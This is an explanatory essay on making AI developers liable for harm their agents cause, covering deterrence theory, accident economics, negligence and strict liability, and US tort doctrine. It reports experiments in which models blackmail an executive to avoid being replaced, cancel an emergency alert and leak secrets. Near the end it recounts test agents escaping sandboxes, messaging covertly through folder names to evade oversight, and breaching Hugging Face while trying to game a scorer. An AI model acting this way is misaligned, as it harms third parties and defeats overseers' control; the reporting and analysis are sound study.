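# Developer Liability as a Substitute for Deterring AI Models

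## Why deterrence is aimed at developers and not at models

Developer liability is a legal duty on the company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model to pay for harm the model causes. It matters more now that many models run as agents, with software that lets them send email, spend money and use other computer systems without a person approving each step. Such an agent can break into a network or defraud a customer without being told to. The prospect of a lawsuit or a prison term keeps many people from doing the same, but it is doubtful that any similar prospect restrains a model. One response is to make the developer liable. The developer decides whether to run or release the model, and the threat of liability gives it a reason to make the model safe.

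### What a threat needs in its target

Deterrence means preventing an act by making the actor expect to lose more from it than they would gain. In the classical version, which the economist Gary Becker set out in 1968, a rational actor obeys a rule when the expected penalty, the size of the penalty times the chance of incurring it, exceeds the benefit of breaking the rule. A thief who stands to gain $1,000 and has a one-in-ten chance of a $5,000 fine faces an expected penalty of $500, so on this account the fine will not stop him.

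A threat works only if its target knows of the penalty and would lose something by it. The target must also have a lasting identity, so that the authorities can find it and connect it with the act, and must change its conduct when the expected penalty changes.

| Condition | Human attacker | Company | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of the penalty | Usually, at least roughly | Yes, through its lawyers | Only if the penalty appears in its training text or its instructions |
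| Something to lose | Freedom, money, reputation | Assets, customers, licences | Nothing that it owns in law |
| A lasting identity | One body, though often an anonymous one online | An entry in a public register | Many copies, some of which exist for minutes |
| Conduct that follows the penalty | Often | Generally assumed, sometimes disputed | In some models, and not always in the intended direction |

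Mukherjee and Chang (2026) note in *Operational Agency* that courts stretched criminal law, with its ideas of guilt and imprisonment, to cover corporations, and that lawyers still argue over whether fines alone can deter an entity that cannot be imprisoned. Unlike a model, though, a company has its own money and managers who read court judgments.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that sanctions work through the actor's body, assets and feelings, and that an AI agent has none of these in the usual sense. A sanction after the event therefore has "no demonstrated effect on the AI agent's next act".

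Working out which AI to punish may be the harder problem. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to speed up the home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and by the time the FBI arrives, some of the models involved no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues explain the difficulty with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna takes the blame whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change what Betty does. If the twins share all their aims, Anna will happily confess so that Betty can carry on. A sanction only deters if it falls on whatever holds the goal, which with AI could be a single conversation, a group of copies or every copy of the model.

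American courts could not impose the sanction anyway. Under current law, as Mukherjee and Chang explain, an AI system is property. It has no rights or duties and cannot be a defendant, and statutes in Idaho and Utah forbid granting it personhood. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, quotes the former Federal Trade Commission official Aaron Rieke on the practical result: "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company."

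### Threats and training

Reinforcement learning can resemble punishment, but it works even if the model expects no penalty. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the attempts, and adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to make low-scoring behaviour less likely. A threat does not change the weights. It can affect behaviour only through what the model reads and computes while working, such as a notice that a certain purchase carries a fine. A court's penalty would change the weights only if someone, normally the developer, retrained the model in response.

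The best-known evidence on threatened models is a set of experiments published in June 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025), Anthropic put 16 models from several developers to work as email agents in simulated companies, often with a harmless goal such as promoting American industry. In one scenario, the company's emails revealed that an executive, Kyle, was about to wipe and replace the model and that he was having an affair. Some versions added that colleagues had tried and failed to change his mind. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Kyle 96 percent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 percent (Fortune, 2025). In a more contrived scenario, with Kyle trapped in a server room that was running out of oxygen, the models cancelled the emergency alert about 60 percent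 of the time on average.

In control runs without a threat of replacement, the only misconduct was a single sample in a hundred in which Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information. But a conflict between the company's plans and the goal in the model's instructions could also trigger misconduct without a threat. In that case, all 16 models leaked secrets to a competitor in at least some runs, even after assurances that refusing would bring no punishment. The rate ranged from 4 percent for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 99 or 100 percent for several others.

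Salib, a law professor, concludes that models follow incentives and that the law should perhaps provide some. The models' behaviour did change sharply when they faced a loss. But the loss was not a penalty for misconduct, because Kyle meant to wipe the model however well it behaved, and blackmail was the way to stop him. A deterrent has to be a loss that the model incurs by misbehaving and can avoid by behaving well. If anything, the experiment counts against threatening capable agents with deletion, since a model may respond by attacking whoever makes the threat. However, the scenarios left the models few harmless options, and some models may have recognised that they were being tested, although they misbehaved less when they suspected a test.

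*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) came closer to an ordinary test of deterrence. Twelve models, ten with open weights, acted as a purchasing assistant in a simulated company. A state regulation called for suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so obeying the rule cost $2,400. Some prompts mentioned no fine. Others described an "unlikely" audit with a $2,400 fine, a "possible" audit with a $4,800 fine, or a "likely" audit with a $7,200 fine.

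The small fine often reduced compliance, although on Becker's account any fine should increase it at least a little. When the prompt stated the rule as a command, Gemini 3 Flash obeyed it every time with no fine, 34 percent of the time with the small fine, and every time with the large one. When the prompt only reported that the regulation existed, the small fine lowered compliance from 93 to 40 percent for Kimi K2.5 and from 60 to 8 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups led to more late pickups, because parents treated the fine as a price. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash, by contrast, always obeyed the command, with or without the small fine. News that another company had paid a fine worked far better than the fine on its own, and raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 percent. With 25 runs per condition,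 any single figure could be off by about ten points.

The fine in these prompts fell on the company that used the assistant, and the model lost nothing. The experiment therefore measures how models weigh a cost to the people they work for. Some weighed it much as a calculating purchasing manager would, which suggests that a penalty on a company can influence a model's behaviour by affecting the company's interests. This influence is unreliable. When the prompt added a board policy of putting cost first, five of the twelve models complied in at most 4 percent of runs, whatever the size of the fine.

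Most of the evidence on penalties that fall on the agent itself comes from games. In a public-goods game, each player decides how many tokens to put into a common pot, and in some versions players can pay to take tokens away from others. According to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raises people's final contributions by about twelve tokens but lowers those of model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens, depending on the size of the model. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) also found that costly punishment had the opposite effect on model agents from its effect on people. Tokens are of no use to a model outside the game, so neither result is much evidence of how an agent would respond to a sanction on resources it needs.

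Some models do respond to a large enough penalty, at least when it falls on their employer, so it is too strong to say that models cannot be deterred. But no existing legal sanction takes anything from a model, and nobody has shown that threatening a model reliably improves its behavior.

Training has worked better on much the same scenarios. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) began with Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of runs across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Further training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for Claude and stories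 about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. None of this training used threats. The gains did not carry over to every situation. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios of this type, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. These results are also Anthropic's measurements of its own models.

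### Property for models, or models that obey the law

If a model cannot be deterred because it has nothing to lose, the law could give it something to lose. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers future systems that match human abilities and pursue goals people do not want. Its game-theoretic models put humans and such systems in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other does, although the conflict would badly harm both. The paper proposes letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, as corporations do. Humans and AI systems could then make small, repeated trades, which would give each side a reason to avoid conflict.

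Arbel and colleagues propose an "algorithmic corporation", owned by humans and run by AI systems. It would hold money and computing power in its own name, and a digital certificate would link each of its acts to its owners. Nearly any goal requires computing power, so the AI systems would protect the corporation's assets and share control only with systems that have the same goals. They would also take precautions against torts, because paying damages would reduce those assets. Corporations that chose their managers badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues argue that these incentives would solve the twin problem and give courts a stable target for liability.

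Arbel and colleagues object to relying on developer liability alone. They compare it to a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's killing spree but could not hold the employee liable. The comparison is somewhat imperfect, since Wal-Mart did not make its employee, whereas a developer trains the model, tests it and chooses whether to release it. They are right, though, that a careful developer may still not know what a model will do, and that checking its every decision would defeat the purpose of using an agent. Their proposal needs new legislation, a registry, and AI systems that plan far enough ahead to protect their assets. To support their claim that agents respond to legal incentives, they rely on an online simulation and the general argument that goal-directed systems adjust to disincentives. The purchasing experiments give that claim mixed support. Krook (2026),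 in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers holding agents themselves responsible for crimes and finds the idea unsatisfying on practical grounds.

Another approach is to build obedience to the law into AI agents themselves. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) considers possible sanctions against an AI agent, such as disabling it, confiscating its assets or destroying it, and finds them hard to design. It then discusses agents that would take what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called the internal point of view, treating a law as an obligation whether or not breaking it carries a penalty. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, argues for designing agents to obey human laws. In theory, such an agent would comply even where no sanction exists, and might respect a law's purpose as well as its letter.

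Present models do not reliably follow the law. Okamoto and colleagues found that when a user of the purchasing assistant pleaded an urgent deadline under a weakly enforced rule, compliance fell to 9 percent or less in all twelve models. An explicit instruction to follow all applicable laws regardless of the user's request restored Qwen 3.5 Flash to 100 percent, but GPT-OSS-120B reached only 45 percent and Mistral Small only 4 percent. Training might work better than an instruction in a prompt, but a developer has to do the work either way, and the law-following proposal does not by itself give the developer a motive to pay for it.

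### The case for suing the developer

Under tort law, victims of wrongful harm can sue for payment. The injured person (the plaintiff) brings a civil case against the person or company she blames (the defendant). No prosecutor takes part and nobody goes to prison. In a typical negligence claim, as Keith summarises it, the plaintiff must show that the defendant had a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that this failure caused an injury the law recognises. If she succeeds, the court orders the defendant to pay damages.

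Damages compensate the victim, and the prospect of paying them may deter the defendant, but other payments can have one effect without the other. Suppose an agent loses $50,000 of a customer's money. A public fund could repay the customer in full without giving the developer any reason to change anything. A $50,000 fine paid to the treasury would give the developer a reason to change but wouldn't compensate the customer. Even with damages, the right amount for compensating the victim can be the wrong amount for deterrence. For example, if one victim in five sues and each of those recovers exactly her loss, the developer pays for a fifth of the harm.

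The argument for using damages as a substitute for deterring the model has four premises:

1. The threat of a sanction does not reliably deter the model.
2. The developer can lower the risk before the model goes into use.
3. The developer takes more care when its expected liability rises, that is, the damages it would have to pay multiplied by the probability of having to pay them.
4. Expected liability tracks expected harm.

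If all four conditions hold, making the developer pay shifts the threat from the model, which cannot feel it, to the developer, which can feel it and has the means to act on it.

The case for developer liability depends less on the first premise than it seems to. If algorithmic corporations came to exist and paid their debts, developer liability would no longer be a substitute for deterring models, but it could still be useful, just as an employer can owe damages alongside an employee.

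Anthropic's training results support the second premise, at least for behaviour that a developer has thought to test for. Krook sets out the contrary view, which goes back to the philosopher Andreas Matthias, that the maker of a machine that learns cannot foresee what it will do and so lacks the control that responsibility requires. But a developer can make a type of act rarer without predicting any particular instance of it, and can also decline to release the model.

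None of the experiments bears on the third premise, which is about managers and budgets.

The fourth looks the most fragile. It requires victims who can trace the harm to a developer, and Arbel and colleagues note that everyone who makes or uses agents has some interest in keeping them hard to trace. It also requires a legal rule that makes the developer pay for acts that no person intended, such as when OpenAI's agents targeted the AI repository Hugging Face during a training run in 2026. Finally, the developer must have enough money, because once the harm exceeds everything it could pay, making the harm ten times worse doesn't increase its expected liability.

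## How the prospect of paying damages changes precautions

The third premise, that a developer takes more care when its expected liability rises, comes from the economic theory of accidents. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed much of the theory informally in 1970, and economists then expressed it mathematically. Shavell (2005) surveys the results in *Liability for Accidents* and credits the first proofs to Brown (1973).

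### The accident model

Suppose a company spends x dollars on care. The probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does H dollars of harm. More spending lowers the probability, but each extra dollar lowers it by less than the one before. The total cost that society can expect is

x + p(x)H

and society does best when the company spends the amount that makes this sum smallest. Below that amount, another dollar of care prevents more than a dollar of expected harm. Above it, another dollar prevents less.

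A company that owes nothing after an accident bears only x, its spending on precautions, so its cheapest choice is to spend nothing. The harm is then an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the deal between the company and its customers. If the company must pay H, the cost of the harm, whenever an accident happens, it bears the cost of both precautions and accidents. The level of spending that is cheapest for the company is then also cheapest for society, and no official has to tell the company which precautions to take.

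Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a $4 trillion catastrophe, and that a $2.5 billion safety measure would cut the chance to 0.1 percent. The measure would reduce expected harm from $8 billion to $4 billion, which is more than enough to justify its cost. A developer that will never have to pay damages skips the measure to save money. One that must pay in full adopts it, because doing so lowers its total expected cost from $8 billion to $6.5 billion.

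Under full liability, the developer buys only the precautions that cost less than the expected harm they prevent. If a second measure cost $3 billion and cut the remaining risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, it would prevent only $2 billion of expected harm, so the developer would refuse it, which is the right decision in the model.

The incentive weakens quickly if the developer expects to pay only part of the loss. If it expects to pay half, the first measure costs $2.5 billion but saves it only $2 billion. The measure is worth buying only if the developer expects to pay at least 62.5 percent of the loss.

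Random errors by courts distort precautions less than consistent ones. In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (Filan, 2024), Weil, a law professor, says jury awards can vary randomly as long as they are not biased in one direction. If a jury is equally likely to award $2 trillion or $6 trillion, the developer still expects to pay $4 trillion on average and adopts the measure, but it would not if juries always awarded $2 trillion. This reasoning, like Shavell's basic model, assumes that the developer cares only about averages.

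Customers can push developers to take precautions without lawsuits if they know how risky each developer's product is. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) illustrates this with restaurants. Diners who know each restaurant's risk of food poisoning will avoid the dirty ones. If they know only the average risk, a restaurant that cleans its kitchen cannot charge more for its meals, so it has no reason to clean. Most buyers of AI systems are probably like the diners who know only the average risk, since they cannot easily tell a well-aligned model from one that merely behaves well in a demonstration. Many victims of a catastrophe would also not be customers.

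A tax on risk could in theory do the same job as liability. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) compares AI with climate change, where economists can estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular emitter. Weil argues that with AI it is hard to measure how much risk a developer's decision adds, but easier to trace a harm to a particular system afterwards. The claim about tracing is rather optimistic for AI agents, whose copies may be gone before anyone investigates.

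### Negligence and strict liability on the same figures

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it owed. Under strict liability, it pays for whatever harm its system causes. For the $2.5 billion measure, the developer's expected costs are:

| Rule | Without the measure | With the measure | Does the developer adopt it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No liability | $0 | $2.5 billion | No |
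| Negligence, and the court can judge the measure | $8 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes |
| Negligence, and the court cannot judge the measure | $0 | $2.5 billion | No |
| Strict liability | $8 billion | $6.5 billion | Yes |

When a court can observe the measure and decide that the developer should have taken it, negligence works as well as strict liability and gives the developer a stronger incentive. Taking the measure saves the developer $5.5 billion under negligence, because it removes all liability, compared with $1.5 billion under strict liability. The stronger incentive is a drawback if the court requires too much, because the developer would spend up to $8 billion on a measure that prevents only $4 billion of expected harm.

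The incentive to adopt the measure is weaker if plaintiffs must also prove that the missing precaution would have prevented the injury, as current law requires according to Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?*. If plaintiffs won only in the half of catastrophes that the measure would have prevented, a developer that skipped it would expect to pay $4 billion, and adopting it would save the same $1.5 billion as under strict liability.

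Under negligence, a court has to decide how much care the developer should have taken, find out how much it took, and measure the harm. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm and establish that the developer caused it. Shavell gives the example of a driver who should check the rear-view mirror. A court cannot find out how often he checked, so it cannot hold him to a standard, and only strict liability gives him a financial reason to check often enough.

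Suppose the $2.5 billion would pay for alignment research into why models deceive their overseers, which no rival does and no industry standard requires. A court would probably not notice if the developer skipped it. Weil imagines that OpenAI runs all the usual tests before releasing a model, and someone then bypasses the safeguards and uses it for a huge internet scam. He argues that OpenAI would probably escape liability, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow every established practice and still take too large a risk. Weil's main economic argument for strict liability is that it would reward a developer for finding better methods.

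Negligence law requires some precautions that no regulation does. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts treat a failure to follow industry practice as evidence of carelessness. But this only helps once an industry practice exists, and they agree that strict liability gives developers a clearer incentive to go further.

Ramakrishnan, one of the three, defends negligence in more detail in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, a jury should be allowed to infer carelessness from the malfunction alone. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it took reasonable care. Victims would then no longer have to identify the precaution the developer failed to take. However, a developer that could show it had taken all the customary precautions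 might still win, so developers would still have little incentive to do unusual research.

Ramakrishnan also discusses an advantage of negligence that the accident model omits. To prove carelessness, plaintiffs have to find out what a company knew and did, and the publicity may hurt the company more than the damages. Victims have less reason to investigate if they can win without proving fault. He doubts that this justifies making every victim prove fault, and the early lawsuits against OpenAI suggest that plaintiffs would investigate anyway. In several of them, plaintiffs allege that the company rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of its safety staff, which makes sense if they hope that serious wrongdoing will bring larger awards.

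### Whether to release the system at all

Precautions are only part of what determines risk. A careful driver who drives twice as far will hit about twice as many pedestrians. Shavell separated the level of care from the level of activity, which for a developer could mean how many systems it trains or how many customers it serves. If z is the amount of activity and b(z) the benefit from it, society wants the largest possible value of

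b(z) − z(x + p(x)H)

A strictly liable company faces this same sum. Under negligence, a company that takes due care pays for its precautions but not for the accidents that happen anyway, so it maximises b(z) − zx and engages in too much of the activity. In Shavell's example, a driver who is liable only for careless driving will drive on a whim, because he does not count the remaining danger to pedestrians.

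The same thing happens through prices when the company sells something. Strictly liable taxi firms add the expected cost of accidents to their fares, so people take fewer taxis. In the AI example, $4 billion of expected harm remains after the developer buys the safety measure. Under strict liability, spreading that amount over 100 million customers would add $40 to what each one pays, while under negligence the developer would leave it out of the price.

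Suppose the developer would earn $5 billion from the system before these costs, and nobody else would benefit. Under negligence, it spends $2.5 billion on the measure, releases the system and makes a profit of $2.5 billion. Society loses $1.5 billion on average, because the measure and the remaining expected harm together cost $6.5 billion. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss itself, so it does not release the system.

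Weil thinks this matters a great deal for AI. *Your AI Breaks It?* notes that after a car accident, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger. Weil expects them to be equally reluctant to ask whether a developer should have trained or released a system at all. In the interview with Filan, he says that a developer unsure of a system's safety should sometimes wait six months for better tools to examine it. Strict liability would make waiting profitable whenever it reduced expected damages by more than the cost of the delay.

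Negligence may cover more of this decision than Weil allows. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a company could plausibly be liable for releasing a system without carefully evaluating how criminals might misuse it. Ramakrishnan writes that a developer needs a stronger justification for releasing a model with more dangerous abilities, which is close to asking whether it should have released the model. Negligence is harder to apply to a developer that runs every customary test, finds a serious remaining risk, and releases the model anyway because the profit is large. A court would have to weigh the value of the whole product against its risk to find that developer negligent. Shavell suggests that courts leave the activity level out of negligence partly because such judgements are difficult. Shavell (2018) also calls it a serious policy mistake to reserve strict liability for uncommon activities,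 since common ones can be dangerous too.

Strict liability works less well when victims can also reduce the risk, because a business that expects full compensation has less reason to limit what an agent can do with its bank account. Courts can refuse damages to careless victims, but a careful victim may still use the agent too much. Shavell proved that no liability rule based on the care each side takes gets both sides' levels of activity right, because each side would have to bear the whole loss to have the right incentive. Both would have it if the injurer paid the state and the victims received nothing, though few people would want such a law. For a catastrophe that mostly harms strangers, the developer's choices matter far more than the victims'.

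### If the developer misjudges the risk

Before release, the developer can act only on its own estimate of the probability of catastrophe. In the example, the measure is worth buying only if the developer believes it lowers that probability by at least 0.0625 percentage points. A developer that puts the risk at a tenth of its true level will value the measure at $400 million and leave it out, even if it fully expects to pay any damages.

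When the developer's mistake is smaller, negligence can lead it to buy a measure that it would refuse under strict liability. Suppose it thinks the measure would cut the risk from 0.1 to 0.05 percent, half the true figures. Under strict liability, it expects to save $2 billion in damages, so it refuses to spend $2.5 billion. Under negligence, if the court can judge the measure and does not require proof that it would have prevented the harm, the developer buys it because doing so removes what it takes to be $4 billion of expected liability. With the tenfold mistake, the developer would not buy the measure under either rule.

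Weil replies that anyone who wants to govern AI has to estimate the risk, and that a regulator has to do so before release, whereas a jury can also consider how the system failed. This is a fair answer to doubts about juries, but it does not help a developer that made its decision years earlier on a bad estimate. He also proposes requiring liability insurance, so that a developer could release a dangerous system only after persuading an insurer to cover it or investors to put up enough money. An insurer has less reason than the developer to be optimistic, but it would also need a way to estimate the risk.

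The problem seems serious because the most confident developers are also the least likely to hold back. A fine for skipping a required test does not depend on the developer's opinion of the risk of catastrophe, so it could influence a company that the prospect of damages would not. But the regulator would have to know which test to require.

### Benefits that the developer does not earn

In the earlier calculation, only the developer gained from the system. Suppose the developer still earns $5 billion, but others, such as patients and businesses, gain $10 billion that it cannot charge for. Releasing the system with the safety measure now leaves society $8.5 billion better off on average. A strictly liable developer still does not release it, because its own costs of $6.5 billion exceed its earnings, whereas under negligence it does.

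Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would have to bear all the costs of its activity while keeping only part of the benefits. He thinks this gap is especially wide for general-purpose models. He points to vaccines, where liability probably drove some useful products off the market, and cites research that credits legal protection for manufacturers with reviving vaccine development. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) gives a longer list of technologies with limited exposure to lawsuits, including rocket launches, social media and most software.

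A list of successes does not show how much the liability protection contributed, and it leaves out the harms that nobody paid for. Nuclear power also has a cap on liability, yet Weil says regulation almost entirely stifled it in the United States. The vaccine case is better evidence, because vaccinating a customer clearly protects other people too.

Weil accepts that AI may bring large benefits to people who do not pay for it. He would subsidise those benefits with grants, tax credits or prizes, and leave liability in place. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $1.5 billion would be enough to make the developer release the system. A negligence rule also in effect subsidises the developer, by relieving it of liability for the remaining $4 billion of expected harm. But the developer would get the same relief if the system helped nobody else, and more if the system were more dangerous.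 Shavell also prefers strict liability with a subsidy.

Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not correct how the model handles individual requests. Suppose someone asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a common medicine. The answer is worth $2 to the user, the developer earns one cent from it, and the expected harm from misuse is ten cents. A strictly liable developer would train the model to refuse. A grant of $1 billion would not change this, because the developer would still expect to lose nine cents on each answer. The subsidy would have to reward useful answers like this one, and he doubts that a legislature could design that. Under negligence, the developer would pay damages only if giving the answer was unreasonable.

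Strict liability could do less damage if it applied only to unusually dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen. Ramakrishnan thinks the boundary would be hard to draw. A model that can attack a power grid by itself would presumably be covered, but it is less clear whether the rule should cover one that finds weaknesses in complicated software, or in simple software. Defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, so releasing a dangerous model could sometimes prevent more harm than it caused.

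Ramakrishnan's argument is strongest where a person misuses helpful information. It is weaker where an agent commits fraud or breaks into a network without being told to, because such behaviour rarely has benefits worth protecting. He accepts that carefully limited strict liability for clear malfunctions would largely avoid his objection, although he would prefer to reach a similar result through negligence. Benefit and harm are harder to separate in the decision to release an agent. A developer cannot sell the agent's useful work without accepting the chance that the agent will misbehave, so liability for misbehaviour may keep the useful work off the market too.

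Strict liability can also produce too little safety research, because the developer that does the research captures only part of the benefit. A discovery that would prevent $4 billion of expected harm at each of four developers would be worth $16 billion to society, but would save the developer that made it only $4 billion in liability. If the research costs $6 billion and the others can copy the result for free, that developer will not pay for it. Weil concedes that liability alone does not solve this and suggests prizes, government subsidies and philanthropy.

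### Races and foreign developers

The accident model also leaves out what a developer loses when a rival gets ahead. Suppose the safety measure takes several months, and the delay lowers the developer's chance of winning a $20 billion market by ten percentage points. That expected loss of $2 billion raises the measure's total cost to $4.5 billion, which is more than the $4 billion it saves in expected damages, so the developer skips it. Most of the $2 billion is not a cost to society, because a rival would win the market instead.

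Making every developer fully liable would not necessarily end the race. If two developers both took the measure, neither would fall behind, but each could still gain by skipping it alone. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that careless firms can also put pressure on careful ones. Liability does reduce the private gain from skipping the measure, in this example from $4.5 billion to $0.5 billion. With a slightly larger liability or a slightly smaller prize, the developer would take the measure.

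Weil agrees that races may need other remedies and mentions exemptions from antitrust law, which would let competitors agree to slow down. Liability also doesn't cover some of the ways one developer can speed up another. Weil considers it implausible, for example, that a court would make Meta pay if it published a model that helped other companies catch up and OpenAI then rushed out a harmful system.

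Developers might also move to countries with weaker rules. They would still owe damages for injuries in a country with strict liability, but that country's courts could do little to collect from a company that kept its assets elsewhere. Weil proposes treaties under which countries would enforce each other's judgments, but doubts that one between the United States and China is feasible. Liability would have even less effect on a state that builds its own systems, because governments are generally immune from such lawsuits and their officials respond more to politics than to damages.

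## Fault, defect and strict liability when an AI agent acts on its own

In deciding between negligence and strict liability, a court in the United States has to start from rules that judges developed for careless drivers, exploding bottles, burst reservoirs and disobedient employees. Economists instead compare the two as though a legislature could simply choose one. The judge-made rules differ from state to state. The American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises them in books called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to.

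### What the plaintiff must prove

Four legal rules could make a developer pay for harm its agent causes. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) treats the same four as the most relevant to insurers.

| Rule | What the plaintiff must prove | Does taking care protect the developer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negligence | The developer owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused a foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates | Yes |
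| Product liability | A business supplied a product that was already defective when it left its hands, and the defect injured her or damaged her property during a foreseeable use | Sometimes |
| Abnormally dangerous activity | The developer carried on an uncommon activity that stays highly risky even with care, and that risk caused the harm | No |
| Employer's liability | An employee of the developer committed a tort in the course of the job | Only if the employee took care too |

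Under every rule, the plaintiff must show that the harm would not have happened without the careless act, the defect or the dangerous activity. She must also show that the harm was of the kind that made the conduct risky, which lawyers call proximate cause. A developer that carelessly gives an agent internet access creates a risk of break-ins, so a break-in meets this requirement. The developer would probably not owe damages to a technician who crashed his car on the way to repair the hacked server.

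Product liability covers several kinds of defect. A cracked bottle has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from its maker's design. A design defect affects every unit. Some courts find a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, and others if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A seller can also be liable for failing to warn of a foreseeable danger. In practice, a seller that took reasonable care over its design and warnings will often win.

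An agent that commits fraud fits these categories awkwardly. According to The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, the Third Restatement defines a malfunction as a departure from what the manufacturer manifestly intended, on the assumption that nearly all malfunctions come from manufacturing defects. The developer did not intend the fraud, but every copy of the model has the same weights, so no copy is faulty in the way a cracked bottle is. A plaintiff would probably do better with the consumer-expectations test, since hardly anyone expects a sales agent to defraud them.

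Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to the English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built above disused mine shafts, and water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but the House of Lords held him liable because he had brought onto his land something likely to cause harm if it escaped. English courts still confine the rule to dangerous things that escape from land.

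American courts turned it into a broader rule about activities such as blasting. The Second Restatement (1977) lists six factors:

- how likely the activity is to cause harm;
- how serious the harm would be;
- whether reasonable care could remove the risk;
- whether the activity is a matter of common usage;
- whether it suits the place where it happens;
- whether its value to the community outweighs its danger.

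The Third Restatement (2010) keeps only two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. As Ramakrishnan notes, common usage was one of six factors in the older version, but in the newer one it rules out strict liability altogether.

An employer's liability does not depend on the employer's own conduct. If a delivery driver speeds and hits a cyclist, the delivery company pays, even if it trained the driver well and told him not to speed.

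### The breach of Hugging Face

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In July 2026, OpenAI ran it on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it also sold to customers, and on a research model that it had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release. OpenAI switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do without them. The agents worked in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. But they could all fetch software packages from the same internal service, Artifactory.

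OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Agents given these tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. On 8 July, one of them began leaving messages for the others in folder names on Artifactory. Within five days, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

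The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, downloaded four private code repositories, and gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to the agents on 20 July.

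OpenAI describes the agents as searching for solutions to copy, but METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built that check, so the agents could have submitted the answers on the first day and passed.

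METR's investigation had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices, relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand long transcripts, and let OpenAI remove non-public information. They did not check OpenAI's account of events before July, and those events matter a great deal in judging whether the company was careless.

Other developers have reported intrusions too. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?*, Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during tests, a Meta model hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" let it onto the internet, and Google made a similar disclosure. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, describes an attack in May on RubyGems, a public registry of software packages, which had to pause new registrations. Independent researchers blamed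 OpenAI's agents, and OpenAI said it was investigating. The firm also mentions reports of attempts on the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI has notified dozens of third parties.

### Was the containment reasonable?

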